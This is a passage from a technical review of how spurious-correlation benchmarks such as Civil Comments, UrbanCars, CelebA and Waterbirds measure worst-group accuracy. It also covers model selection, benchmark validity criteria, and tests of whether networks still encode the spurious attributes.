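| Version of Civil Comments | Training comments | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identities | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 |
| Any identity mentioned | 269,038 | 148,186 | 12,731 |

The merged version has less sampling error and gives group DRO more examples to learn from. But it can't show whether a model treats comments about Muslims differently from comments about Christians. If a model classified 40% of a group of 1,000 comments correctly, and 80% of the 11,700 others merged with it, its accuracy on the merged group would be 77%. A worst-group score for Civil Comments therefore means little unless the paper specifies which groups it used. Alloula and colleagues used yet another grouping, with mentions of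 gender as the attribute and mentions of religion as the subgroup.

Even the name of a measure can be misleading. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares its method, ULE, with earlier results on UrbanCars:

| Method | Average accuracy | Reported worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ULE | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 34.0% |
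| SPARE | 96.6% | 76.9% |
| JTT | 95.9% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | 95.5% | 50.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% |

The two columns rank the methods very differently. Ordinary training falls from second by average accuracy to last by worst-group accuracy, while group DRO rises from last to second. However, several of the worst-group figures, including those for ordinary training and group DRO, match Li and colleagues' accuracies on images where both attributes conflict. Each of those accuracies combines two groups, one for each type of car, so the true worst-group accuracy could be lower. If ULE's 71.6% is a minimum over all eight groups, the comparison puts ULE at a disadvantage.

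Lynch and colleagues score Spawrious by average test accuracy. This is more informative than in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars, because every test image in the many-to-many versions has a background that the training data paired with other breeds. The average can still hide a breed that the model nearly always gets wrong. Group DRO had slightly higher average accuracy than ordinary training on the hard many-to-many version, and higher worst-group accuracy in Alavi's many-to-many experiments. But these are separate experiments with only two methods in common, so they can't show whether a full ranking would change under worst-group accuracy.

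### Other measures and model selection

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher unweighted mean accuracy on the datasets where they plotted the two. The UrbanCars example shows that this needn't hold when a method addresses only one of two shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of the examples a model assigns to a label that really have that label, whereas accuracy within a group that has only one label is the share of the group's examples that the model labels correctly.

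A model can have higher worst-group accuracy than another but lower precision. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 10,000 patients. One model detects 60 of the 100 cases and raises false alarms for 1% of the healthy patients. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and 60 of its 159 positive diagnoses are correct, a precision of 38%. Another model detects 90 cases and raises false alarms for 10% of the healthy patients. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but only 90 of its 1,080 positive diagnoses are correct, a precision of 8%. Which model is better depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are. Yang and colleagues warn about this trade-off in medical diagnosis in particular.

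The measure used to choose a model also affects its worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets, and compared them with an ideal rule that always stops at the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points of worst-group accuracy on average, and 30.9 points on the CheXpert X-rays. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, lost only 1.8 points on average.

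That rule may work less well on a dataset like UrbanCars, where the two types of car are equally common and the shortcuts are equally strong for both. On validation data with the same distribution as the training set, a model that uses only the background would be 95% accurate on each class, so worst-class accuracy would not reveal its reliance on the background.

*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) reports an extreme case on CelebA, using a network trained with JTT and an added penalty. Among the versions saved during training, the one with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of zero, while the one chosen by worst-group accuracy reached 73.9%.

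### Do benchmarks rank methods alike?

A method that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs in varied contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

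Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training should produce clearly different accuracies on different groups.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

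$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

A high $K$ means reweighting helps a lot. Unlike the mutual information between label and attribute, $K$ also depends on how easily the model can learn each of them. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and rose when they added noise to the birds.

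The table shows their results for seven benchmarks. The middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
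| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Civil Comments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three criteria and that MultiNLI fails the third. But the criteria have no fixed thresholds. MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, passes the second criterion, although its spread is only 0.8 points larger than ImageNetBG's. $K$ is −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that spurious correlation is not that dataset's main difficulty and may explain why methods rank so differently on it than on Waterbirds.

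Of the 22 methods, group DRO, resampling, reweighting and CRT (which retrains the final layer on balanced classes) combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This rule gave the best result or tied for it on five of the eight datasets they tested. But on MetaShift it scored 72.3%, against 80.0% for the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks. That one loss makes the rule about half a point worse on average over the eight datasets, so choosing by the average over valid benchmarks is at least as well supported.

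The benchmarks did not include UrbanCars or Spawrious. $K$ also describes only the worst group, so a dataset with a single strong shortcut could have the same value as one with several weaker shortcuts.

### Does a high score mean that the attribute is gone?

A network can have high worst-group accuracy and still represent the spurious attribute in its features. Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA with a ResNet-18 trained by group DRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They froze all but its final layer and trained a new final layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got when they did this with an ordinarily trained network. Another linear classifier, trained to predict gender from the frozen features, was right 92.5% of the time. Based on the group shares in the training data, always guessing "woman" would be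 right about 58% of the time.

These results do not show that the original group DRO classifier used gender, as Deng and colleagues state explicitly. The classifier's final layer may have ignored gender information that the new final layer used. Accuracy on each group is still the relevant measure for someone who uses the classifier unchanged. The gender information in the features matters when someone reuses them to train a new classifier and has only biased data.

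To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues add a penalty during training. Let $\mu_{c,s}$ be the average feature vector of training images with label $c$ and attribute value $s$. With $N_c$ labels and $d$ features, the penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{c} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0} \rVert^2}{d}$$

It pulls the average blond man towards the average blond woman, and does the same for people with other hair colours. The table shows its effect on group DRO.

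| Test on CelebA | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, original classifier | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy, new final layer trained on biased data | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of predicting gender from the features | 92.5% | 72.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy after 30 more epochs of ordinary training | 42.6% | 44.4% |

Worst-group accuracy differs by less than two points between the original classifiers, but by 23 points after the final layer is replaced. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when ordinary training continued on the whole network, as the last row shows.

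When there are several attributes, the method averages one penalty per attribute, which does not directly align every combination of them. On UrbanCars, Deng and colleagues report that the penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 87.5%. But their table gives the same figures for in-distribution accuracy, which would be possible only if every group were equally accurate, so one set may be a copying error. They ran the tests with a new final layer only on CelebA, with one spurious attribute.

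Park and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds. When they plotted the features of a group DRO network in two dimensions, images with the same label still formed separate clusters for land and water backgrounds. Such plots can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the test with a new final layer.

Testing whether a model uses an attribute, and doesn't merely encode it, requires changing the attribute and measuring the response. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare a model's score for its predicted class on an image $x$ and on a copy $x'$ without the cue. They then run the original image again, but at layer $l$ they replace the features at the cue's location with those from the copy. If $z$ is the score and $z_l$ the score after this replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

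$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

A value near 1 means the cue's effect still depends on features at its original location, and a value near 0 means replacing them no longer helps. Wang and Lu found that information about the cue first spreads to other locations while $W_l$ stays high, and that $W_l$ falls only in later layers. Looking for a shortcut only at its original location in those later layers could therefore miss its remaining influence.
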